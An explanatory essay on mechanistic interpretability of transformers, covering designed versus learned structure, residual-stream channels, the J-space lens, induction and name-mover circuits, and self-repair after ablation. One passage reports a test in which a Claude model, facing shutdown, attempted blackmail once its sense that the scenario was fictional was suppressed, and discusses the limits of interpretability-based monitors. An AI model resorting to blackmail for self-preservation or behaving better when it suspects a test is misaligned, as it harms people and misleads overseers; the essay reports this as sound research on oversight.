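# Designed architecture and the effective architecture a neural network learns

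## What "architecture" means for a trained network

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first fix the network's overall plan, and training then adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to what the engineers wanted. Engineers usually use "architecture" to mean this plan, which specifies the operations the network contains, the order in which they run, and which values can reach which others. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks often use the word to mean the working organisation they find there, that is, which parts do which job and which parts pass information to which. The plan is the designed architecture, and the organisation that training produces within it is the effective architecture.

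GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how much the effective architecture can differ from the designed one. Its specification lists 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer (a head is a component that moves information between words) and the widths of the vectors that pass between them. It doesn't assign any head to copying names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and found three heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. When they passed names through each head's weights, the name was among the five words the head promoted most more than 95% of the time for those three heads, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. According to *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), each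 of the three heads also implements many other relations.

Nobody at OpenAI designed a name copier. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write more generally in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This matters for safety because a limit in the designed architecture holds for every network trained with it, whereas a pattern in the weights holds for the network where someone found it and can be undone by further training.

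### How a transformer computes

GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual description of its internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's place in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps for each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then one layer does this:

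$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attn is the layer's attention step, and MLP is the MLP layer that follows it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Each step adds its output to the stream without overwriting what is already there. The stream after any layer therefore equals the starting vectors plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far, so researchers can ask what a single head contributed. Training can divide this shared stream into separate channels, and a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

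The attention step runs several heads in parallel and sums their outputs. At each position, a head computes a query for that position and a key for every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the key's position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at the query's position. The learned parameters that determine which positions a head attends to are separate from those that determine what it adds to the stream.

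The MLP layer processes each position's vector independently of the others. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron and projects the result back into the stream. After the last layer, an output step called the unembedding converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program outside the network picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text.

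At those widths, Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results. The network could handle this through superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions or neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a direction, or some other structure in the vectors, that stands for a concept and affects what the model does. A space of many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Under superposition, individual neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have repeatedly found such neurons, but Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because neurons can come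 to respond to several concepts even when there is room for every feature. Whatever the cause, the parts in the specification need not match the parts that perform distinct functions in the trained network. Sharkey and colleagues report that a single attention head can also serve several functions.

### Four things people call architecture

People use "architecture" loosely for four things. The first is the computation graph, the full map of operations and the values that flow between them. The second is the training recipe, which consists of the data, the random starting weights and the rule for updating them. The third is the organisation of the trained weights, such as GPT-2's name-copying heads. The fourth is the software around the network, which writes the prompt, picks a token from the probabilities, stores text and calls tools.

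Engineers choose the graph, the recipe and the software directly. They influence the organisation of the weights only through the graph and the recipe, and must inspect the trained network to learn what that organisation is. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) identifies a single model by its architecture, initial parameters and dataset, since any of them may affect which mechanisms appear.

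*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares tiny networks whose weights people set by hand with networks of the same layout that learned their weights, and counts the groups of neurons that a statistical test links together. For one layout, the hand-built network had 22 such groups on each of four sets of inputs, while the trained network had between 24 and 220, depending on the inputs. The exact counts are uncertain, because in five of the eight trained cases they change with the statistical correction. The networks are also much smaller than GPT-2, so the result may not carry over to models of that size. Still, the layout alone clearly did not determine how the neurons in these networks worked together.

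### Hard constraints and expected uses

Some properties of a trained network do follow from the graph alone. When a GPT-style model processes a text, a head at position 7 may look at positions 1 to 7 and no further, because the computation sets the attention weight on every later position to zero. This is causal masking. MLP layers move nothing between positions, so they offer no other route, and stacking layers does not open one: if the vectors at positions 1 to 7 contain nothing from position 8 after one layer, the next layer finds nothing from position 8 there to pass on. The argument never mentions the weights. A limit like this is a hard constraint. It holds for every setting of the weights, because the graph contains no path that would break it. (The number of layers imposes another, on how many steps of computation can follow one another before the model writes a token.)

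Nothing comparable makes a given head process grammar. A designer may well assume that some head will, but that is an expected use, an assumption about a part's role that the graph does not enforce. The graph also does not favour one head over another in the same layer. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Trott concludes that there is no intrinsic reason why the head with a given number should do the same job in two training runs.

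Ordinary descriptions can easily blur this distinction. Barez and colleagues describe attention heads as mainly moving information between positions, and MLP layers as often transforming features and retrieving facts. An MLP layer cannot move information between positions because the computation graph doesn't allow it. But the graph doesn't require MLP layers to retrieve facts, and researchers learned that they do by studying trained models.

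Even a hard constraint may secure less than its designers hoped. Suppose engineers restrict every head to the 100 positions before its own, so that text from far back cannot influence the answer. A head in the first layer can still copy something 100 positions forward, a head in the second layer can carry it 100 further, and after 12 layers it may have travelled 1,200 positions. This is called routing around a constraint. The network satisfies the restriction but lacks the property the restriction was meant to secure, because information takes another permitted path. The graph shows that the relay is possible, but whether a trained network uses it depends on the weights, and only experiments can settle it.

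### How researchers test a claim about learned structure

Such experiments often concern a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John sentences has 26 heads in seven classes. The obvious test is ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what the network can no longer do. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the part's usual average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name a head was carrying but preserves the fact that it was carrying a name.

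If knocking out a part makes the behaviour collapse, the network needed that part, or at least could not cope with an internal state it had never met in training. If the behaviour doesn't change, we can conclude much less. When Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, the model still performed well, but when they knocked out all of those layers together, it could no longer do the task. They also found backup heads, which start copying names only when the heads that normally do so are knocked out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

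Patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of, for example, one MLP layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Both prompts are in English and concern the location of a landmark, so any change must come from the difference in landmark.

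The direction of the copying matters because working in only one direction can miss components involved in the behaviour. Suppose the model answers correctly on a clean prompt and fails on a corrupted version of it. Copying clean values into the corrupted run shows which parts suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into the clean run shows which parts the behaviour needs. If a component C responds only when A and B both do, restoring A or B alone has no effect because the other is still corrupted. A search by restoring therefore finds C but misses A and B, whereas a search by breaking finds all three. If either A or B is enough to drive C, the search by breaking misses A and B, and the search by restoring finds them.

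Patching also misses whatever the two prompts share. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads identifies the parts that handle the person, but not any part that determines that the answer should be a country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, accordingly calls evidence strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. Few circuits meet this standard. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

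Removing five heads may hurt a model whichever five they are, so as a control researchers also remove the same number of random heads from the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeats this control with eight further random draws on models of about a billion weights. In OLMo 1B, the random removals barely changed the score (a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points, close to the normal level). In Pythia 1B, the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn, so a single draw provided little evidence. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever random removals have a large or unexpected effect.

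A stricter test is to compare a trained network with an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as a few active features from a large dictionary, to trained transformers and to copies with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation for each feature, and a score measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A high score therefore doesn't prove that training created the structure, since it may reflect regularities in the text itself. Training still made a difference that the score missed. In later layers, the trained networks' features responded to a wider range of tokens, as more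 abstract features would, while the random networks' features responded mostly to one or a few.

A claim can pass all these tests and still describe an accident of one training run. Replication checks for this by training the same design again from other random starting weights and looking for the same structure. Trott did this for heads that attend to the token just before the current one, using nine runs of each of four model sizes. These heads emerged at about the same time, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied considerably. Trott adds that an attention pattern alone does not establish what a head is for. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of a GPT-style design, most of them 50 times, and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every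 other run. On a scale where 1 means identical attention patterns, layer 1 of an eight-layer model scored 1.0 and layer 5 about 0.70. Heads were also substantially more stable across runs with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, than with plain Adam.

The claim that some head in the middle layers does a certain job may still hold after retraining, even if the same claim about one numbered head does not. A safety monitor that watches one numbered head would therefore need to be rechecked after every training run. Coarser structure is more consistent across runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes the same large-scale layout in four training runs of a small model, and Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varied much less between runs than the heads that write to it.

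## The residual stream: one shared vector that training divides into channels

Designers fix the width of the residual stream (768 numbers per token position in GPT-2 small) and the rule that each component adds its output to it. They don't set aside any of the 768 numbers for grammar, names or anything else. Yet a head in layer 3 can pass a specific signal to a head in layer 7 through this vector while dozens of other components write to it.

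One might guess that training gives each coordinate a job, so that coordinate 12, say, comes to mean "plural". The graph gives it no particular reason to. Components don't read coordinates one at a time. They multiply the whole vector by a learned matrix, and they write through a learned matrix as well. Suppose we take a trained network and rotate its stream, replacing every writing matrix $W$ with $QW$ and every reading matrix $R$ with $RQ^\top$, where $Q$ is any rotation. What a reader picks up from a writer depends on the product of their matrices, and

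$$(RQ^\top)(QW) = RW$$

because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Every coordinate now holds a different number, but the network's output is the same for every text. (GPT-2's layer normalisation treats coordinates slightly unequally, but we can first absorb that part into the neighbouring matrices.) So no coordinate has a meaning built into it. The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rotating them would change the result.

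A channel here is a direction, or a small set of directions (a subspace), that one component writes to and another reads from. If a head adds a vector of length 3 to the stream, and a later component measures the stream along a direction at angle $\theta$ to that vector, the component picks up $3\cos\theta$ from the head. That is 3 if the directions coincide, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Outputs from other components barely affect this measurement if their directions are nearly at right angles to the one being measured, as in superposition.

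### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to look for channels in the weights, without running the model. Their composition score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}$$

where $W$ is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, $R$ is the matrix through which the later one reads, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. For a pair of heads there are three versions, because the earlier head's output can enter the later head's queries, its keys or its values.

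When the writer and the reader each use a single direction, $C$ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so $C^2$ is 0.25. By chance, $C^2$ would average 1/768, or about 0.0013, because the squared cosines between any direction and 768 mutually perpendicular axes add up to 1. Richard Wang (2026) proves in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that $C^2$ has this same average for writers and readers of any shape when their relative orientation is random. The pair at 60 degrees therefore has a $C^2$ 192 times the chance average.

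A real head in GPT-2 small reads and writes up to 64 directions, so $C^2$ is an average of the squared cosines over all pairs of directions, weighted by how strongly each head uses them. Suppose two heads use all their directions equally. If all 64 coincide, $C^2$ is 1/64, which is 12 times chance. If exactly one coincides and the rest are oriented at random, the heads share a perfect channel one direction wide, but $C^2$ is about 0.0015, barely above the chance value of 0.0013.

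### Narrow channels between distant heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran into this problem in GPT-2 small. They computed composition scores for heads that they already knew to interact, from the Mary-and-John circuit. In that circuit, a head in layer 3 detects that "John" occurs twice. "Inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 pick up that signal and make a name-copying head in layer 9 attend less to "John", so that it copies "Mary" instead. The pairs that interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

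They then split each head's matrix into 64 pieces with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. The connections stood out when they scored each piece separately. One piece of a layer 8 head scored five standard deviations above the average piece for its connection to the copying head. The layer 3 head reached the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces. So heads several layers apart were passing information through one or two dimensions out of 768.

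A high score shows only that two directions line up, so Merullo and colleagues also edited the weights. They measured how much more the copying head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John", then deleted one piece of one inhibition head. Deleting the highest-scoring piece generally reduced this preference by 7–14%, although for one of the four inhibition heads it made little difference. These reductions came from removing only one of a head's 64 pieces, with the other inhibition heads left in place.

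A second experiment showed that the channel carries a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. The researchers took 200 sentences, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first, and replaced an inhibition head's output with a point on the line that its main piece writes to. Moving the point one way along the line made the copying head avoid whichever name came first, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second. The same intervention on random heads, or on other pieces of the same heads, had no such effect.

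The same mechanism helps explain why language models often fail to recall an item from a list, and do worse as the list grows, even though attention can reach every earlier item equally well. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had learned to mark list positions within a three-dimensional subspace of its 768-dimensional residual stream, and that this subspace becomes crowded when there are many items. When they intervened on this mechanism, accuracy on their list task often improved by over 20%.

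However, they found no such low-dimensional channel between the heads that attend to the previous token and the induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

### A map of the channels that the weights permit

Merullo and colleagues started from a known behaviour and looked for the channels behind it. Wang instead scored every pair of writer and reader, including individual neurons, in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion weights. GPT-2 small has 630 million candidate pairs. Wang used algebra to avoid multiplying the full matrices, so scoring them takes 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, or 11 minutes for the largest Pythia.

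In each model, between 70% and 89% of head pairs had scores more than two standard deviations from chance. In models with random starting weights, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from chance in either direction, so training produces nearly all of these deviations. In the two Pythia models that Wang followed through training, heads first came to overlap, and only later did some of them separate. Within the first thousand steps, 61–84% of the query and key connections were already above chance, and none were below it. Pairs with unusually little overlap first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their number kept growing until the end of training.

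So many pairs score far from chance that an above-chance score doesn't show which ones are important. Wang therefore compared each pair with typical trained pairs of the same kind, the same number of layers apart, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small. An algorithm that looks for densely connected groups divided the heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, although the algorithm had no information about what any head does. In the map of connections, the head that writes most strongly into the keys of every induction head was one that attends to the previous token, as earlier work on induction would predict. Merullo and colleagues found no narrow channel for this kind of connection. The two results may be compatible, since a score for whole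 matrices is best at detecting overlap that is spread over many directions.

To test the 30-head community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict random tokens from its weights alone, so any improvement on the second block must come from copying within the text. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values eliminated 94.7% of that improvement. Freezing 30 random heads, with the same number from each layer, typically eliminated 1.9%, and freezing only the five induction heads eliminated 60.8%. Removing any one of the other 25 heads has little effect, but together they provide backup that a search for individual induction heads would miss. The result held in six models, but it is less precise in the larger ones, where the community can include more than half of a layer's heads.

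Wang then looked for directions that matter to the whole network. He pooled the scores of all heads to find the ten directions they use most, and of these chose the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about the token. Removing just those two dimensions from the stream at every layer destroyed between 82% and 96% of in-context copying in six models. In the largest Pythia, that is 2 dimensions out of 4,096. Removing two random dimensions had almost no effect. (Wang left GPT-Neo out of this comparison because there even random deletions destroyed 60–98% of copying.)

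At least in the Pythia models, this result is not good evidence of a dedicated copying channel, because deleting the two dimensions damaged much more than copying. The deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by between 1.3 and 9.7 nats, and by at least 8.1 nats in the three Pythia models. A rise of one nat means that the probability assigned to the correct next token falls, on a typical token, by a factor of 2.7. A model that assigned equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a total loss of 10.8 nats. The Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text of any kind, so they would be expected to lose copying too. GPT-2 small gives better evidence for a dedicated channel. Deleting the two dimensions raised its loss by 1.6 nats and destroyed 92.3% of its copying, while deleting the two directions along which its activity varies most raised the loss by 7.0 nats and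 destroyed 87.4%.

Wang acknowledges a more basic limit: the map shows which channels the weights permit but does not measure what passes through them. A high score means that if the earlier component writes in a certain direction, the later one will read it. On a given text, the earlier component may write nothing in that direction, or a third component may cancel what it wrote. Checking this requires running the model and looking at what is in the stream.

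### A channel for concepts the model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger structure of this kind. They looked for directions in the stream that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. They studied the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked their main results on two other Claude models.

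Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to the stream at one layer and one position. That change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this effect for very small changes. The researchers averaged it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

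Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the unembedding gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. On any single prompt, a direction may promote a word for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over a thousand prompts leaves the direction's general tendency to promote the word.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions together may well span the whole stream, but only a few are active at once. In the middle layers, about 25 are typically active at a given position. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors built by adding up a few of these directions (usually at most 25) with positive weights. The active directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The J-space has no fixed set of dimensions,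 and the dimensions it uses also carry everything else in the stream. The 10% figure therefore doesn't mean that the J-space occupies a tenth of the dimensions, as *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, points out.

The researchers showed that later layers use this content by swapping one direction for another mid-computation. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The lens detects "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

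The most informative control used representations of the unspoken concept obtained without the lens. The researchers split each one into a J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder, which had several times the variance, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space directions at their original values. So most of the remainder's effect came through the J-space.

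Gurnee and colleagues also tried removing the channel. At each position, across a band of layers, they deleted the ten most active directions, except those for words the model was about to output, because deleting those would have blocked the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. But the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and pick out an answer from a passage about as well as before. Performance on grade-school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced what the stream would otherwise have had to hold.

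The same information can take both routes. In one experiment, researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model read a passage in Spanish. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore doesn't rely on the direction it uses to name the language when it continues writing in Spanish.

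Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the J-space emerged during training and was not designed. The weights appear to favour it. In the middle layers, the MLP layers amplify J-space directions about ten times as strongly as random ones, but give no such boost to the directions that individual neurons write to. A small set of attention heads also copies J-space content between positions. When the researchers disabled those heads, about a third of the lens's top 25 words changed at the most affected layers, compared with 14% when they disabled random heads. Disabling the copying heads changed the predicted next token at only 5% of positions.

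### How far to trust the lens

The method is partly circular in the experiments on naming things, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, because a search for directions that cause a model to say words will find directions connected with what the model says. That doesn't explain why the same directions carry the unspoken middle step of a calculation. In those cases, however, the direction for "France" might overlap with the one for "Paris", so that swapping countries also inserts the new answer. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer itself. The middle-step swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which would be strange if both worked through the answer.

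Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested this independently. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a collection that Anthropic invited, he reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He is persuaded that models have a shared space for intermediate results. But on some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step, so the overlap explanation may be right in some cases. He is also not convinced by some of the finer claims about the space's properties, which may have other explanations or may not hold in other models.

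The swaps also fail often. The researchers tested whether one swap could redirect many different questions about the same country, month, animal or number. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were more common when the original concept had appeared only weakly in the lens. One likely reason is that the lens has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", for example, shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up clearly.

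The division between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is also less clear than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but a quiz of open-ended factual questions was one of the tasks on which performance fell below Haiku's level. Gurnee and colleagues say in their discussion that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

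### What a monitor could read

This is an attractive place to look for someone who wants to oversee a model. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for those words and similar ones, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Anyone who judged the model by its behaviour alone would have thought it safer than it was.

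A transformer's specification gives the width of the residual stream but not the directions of the J-space, so researchers have to work these out from each trained model. Nanda found that ten prompts of 128 tokens seemed to be enough. The architecture also doesn't guarantee that a model will use the J-space, which is a harder problem. Nanda suggests that a concept gets a common direction when many parts of the network need it, and that two circuits that communicate only with each other may use a different one. The position signal that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 is probably an example of the second case, since it represents a place in the sentence rather than a word.

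Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point about well-practised behaviour. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it must track how many characters it has used, but the count doesn't appear in the lens unless someone asks for it. A harmful behaviour that training had made equally routine might not appear there either. They therefore recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several and don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

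## Attention heads and neurons as specialised modules

The channels in the residual stream connect parts that do recognisable jobs, although these parts start out alike. The 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small have matrices of the same sizes, and before training they differ only in the random numbers that fill those matrices. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP layer. After training, one head copies names, another attends to the previous token, and some neurons matter for arithmetic but hardly at all for grammar.

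Evidence from trained networks gives little support to the hope that we can make a model safe by deleting an attention head that does something dangerous. We might hope for this if we call a specialised head or neuron a module and expect it to behave like a module in software.

### How an induction head works

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, they raise the score of B. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, describe how small transformers do this with two heads in different layers. Take the text A B C A, at positions 1 to 4:

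1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at position 2 attends to position 1 and copies A into the stream at position 2. That stream now holds B, together with a note that A came just before it.
2. In the later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the notes. The best match is position 2, where the note contains A.
3. The induction head takes its value from position 2, which is B, and adds it to the stream at position 4. This raises the score of B as the next token.

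A network can also do this with a duplicate-token head, which at position 4 attends to the earlier A and records its position, 1. The induction head then attends to the next position and copies the token there. In both versions the induction head attends from position 4 to position 2 and promotes B, so its attention pattern doesn't show which kind of information it uses.

Either version takes two layers, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and can't use each other's output. A one-layer transformer therefore can't contain this mechanism, whatever its weights. A deeper transformer can contain it, but nothing in the specification requires it to.

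Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a block of random tokens, repeated once. During the second block, a head in layer 5 attended mostly to the token that had followed the current token in the first block. During the first block, when there was nothing to match, it attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text.

Olsson and colleagues reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads form abruptly, at the point in training when models suddenly get better at using earlier text to predict later text. An induction head that relies on a previous-token head can't work until that head has formed. In Trott's runs, previous-token heads emerged after roughly 1,000 steps.

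### The indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also contains induction heads, but they do a different job there. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each sentence introduces two people, repeats one of their names as the subject of the main clause, and stops just before the other's name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was 49%.

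The circuit works roughly as a person could, by listing the names, striking out any that occurs twice and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found it by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target, so that no other head in between could pass on the change. When the target was the final scores, a few heads in the last layers had the largest effects. The researchers then made those heads' queries the target to find out which earlier heads influenced them, and continued back towards the input.

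In the example sentence, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the first one's position into the residual stream. Previous-token heads copy "John" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". This would ordinarily make "went" more likely to come next, but here later heads use the induction heads' output to identify that "John" has appeared before and where. Four inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and reduce the attention that the three name movers give to "John". The name movers give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average and copy it to the output.

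Two negative name movers instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. The seventh class, the backup name movers, takes over if the regular name movers fail.

The researchers tested whether the circuit could do the task as well as the whole model, whether it contained every head the model used, and whether it contained any the model didn't need. The circuit did considerably better than a simpler one they used for comparison, but failed the hardest tests.

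### A head beside an engineered module

A trained attention head can look like a routine in an ordinary program while lacking four of its properties. A routine that sorts a list, for example, does one job. Its programmer has specified an interface, in which a list goes in and the same items come out in order. The routine works the same way whatever the rest of the program contains. If someone deletes it, we know that sorting will break, along with any code that calls it.

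An attention head can have more than one function. Induction heads, for example, continue repeated sequences in one setting and help to rule out a name in another. Name mover heads also implement many relations besides copying. Wang and colleagues studied the circuit on one kind of sentence, so their names for the classes of heads describe what the heads do there. The same head may do something else in a French recipe or a computer program.

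Heads have no specified interface. Each one reads the stream through matrices that training fitted to whatever earlier components wrote. The inhibition heads send their signal along one or two directions, and the signal works only because training fitted the name movers to read those directions. In another network with the same specification but different starting weights, the same signal would probably not work.

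How independent a head is from its neighbours is harder to judge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, measured how well one head can stand in for another in the same layer. They delete head $i$ and record how much the model's output changes, $D_i$. Then they multiply the output of head $j$ by whichever factor brings the model's output closest to the original, and record the change that remains, $D_{i\to j}$. The substitutability is

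$$S_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{D_{i\to j}}{D_i}$$

If deleting a head changes the output by 0.010, and rescaling another head reduces the change to 0.006, then $S$ is 0.4.

The best available substitute made up for 27% of the damage on average in a Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion weights, and 44% in one with 14 billion. Larger models have more heads to choose from, which explains part of the rise, but the figure still rose from 16% to 27% when the researchers allowed only two candidates.

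The best substitute for a head also depends on the input. In tests on an image model with five candidates for each head, the best candidate stayed the same 83% of the time after a slight change in the image's colours, but only 17% of the time between different images, which is about what picking at random would give. Chen and colleagues also could not predict good substitutes from similarity between the heads' weights or outputs, which had almost no correlation with substitutability.

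These percentages measure what is possible, not what the network does by itself. The researchers chose each factor by comparing the result with the intact model's output, and a network with a missing head has no access to that output. But networks do compensate for missing heads in other ways.

### Self-repair after ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, deleted all three name movers from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between the two names' scores, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. This drop of about a tenth understates the name movers' role in the behaviour, because the eight backup heads raised their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they deleted the name movers and also held the backups at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. Deleting both groups did 1.9 times as much damage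 as the separate deletions added together.

McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grows new heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024) identified layer normalisation as one cause. It rescales the stream according to its overall size, so deleting one contribution can enlarge all the others. Compensation also occurs because a head that suppresses what earlier heads promote has less to suppress once those heads are deleted. Rescaling plays only a small part for the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling constant, the backups kept about 80% of the importance they had gained.

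Backups are hard to find in advance. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a head with no role if researchers measure heads only in the intact model. Their method therefore deletes each candidate twice, once with the primary heads in place and once without them, and ranks the candidates by how much larger the effect is without them. For a randomly chosen pair of one of the eight known backups and one of the 133 other candidates, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model and 50% for chance.

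The researchers also deleted other trios of heads that did about as much damage as deleting the name movers. The ranking was then no better than chance at identifying the backups. So the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

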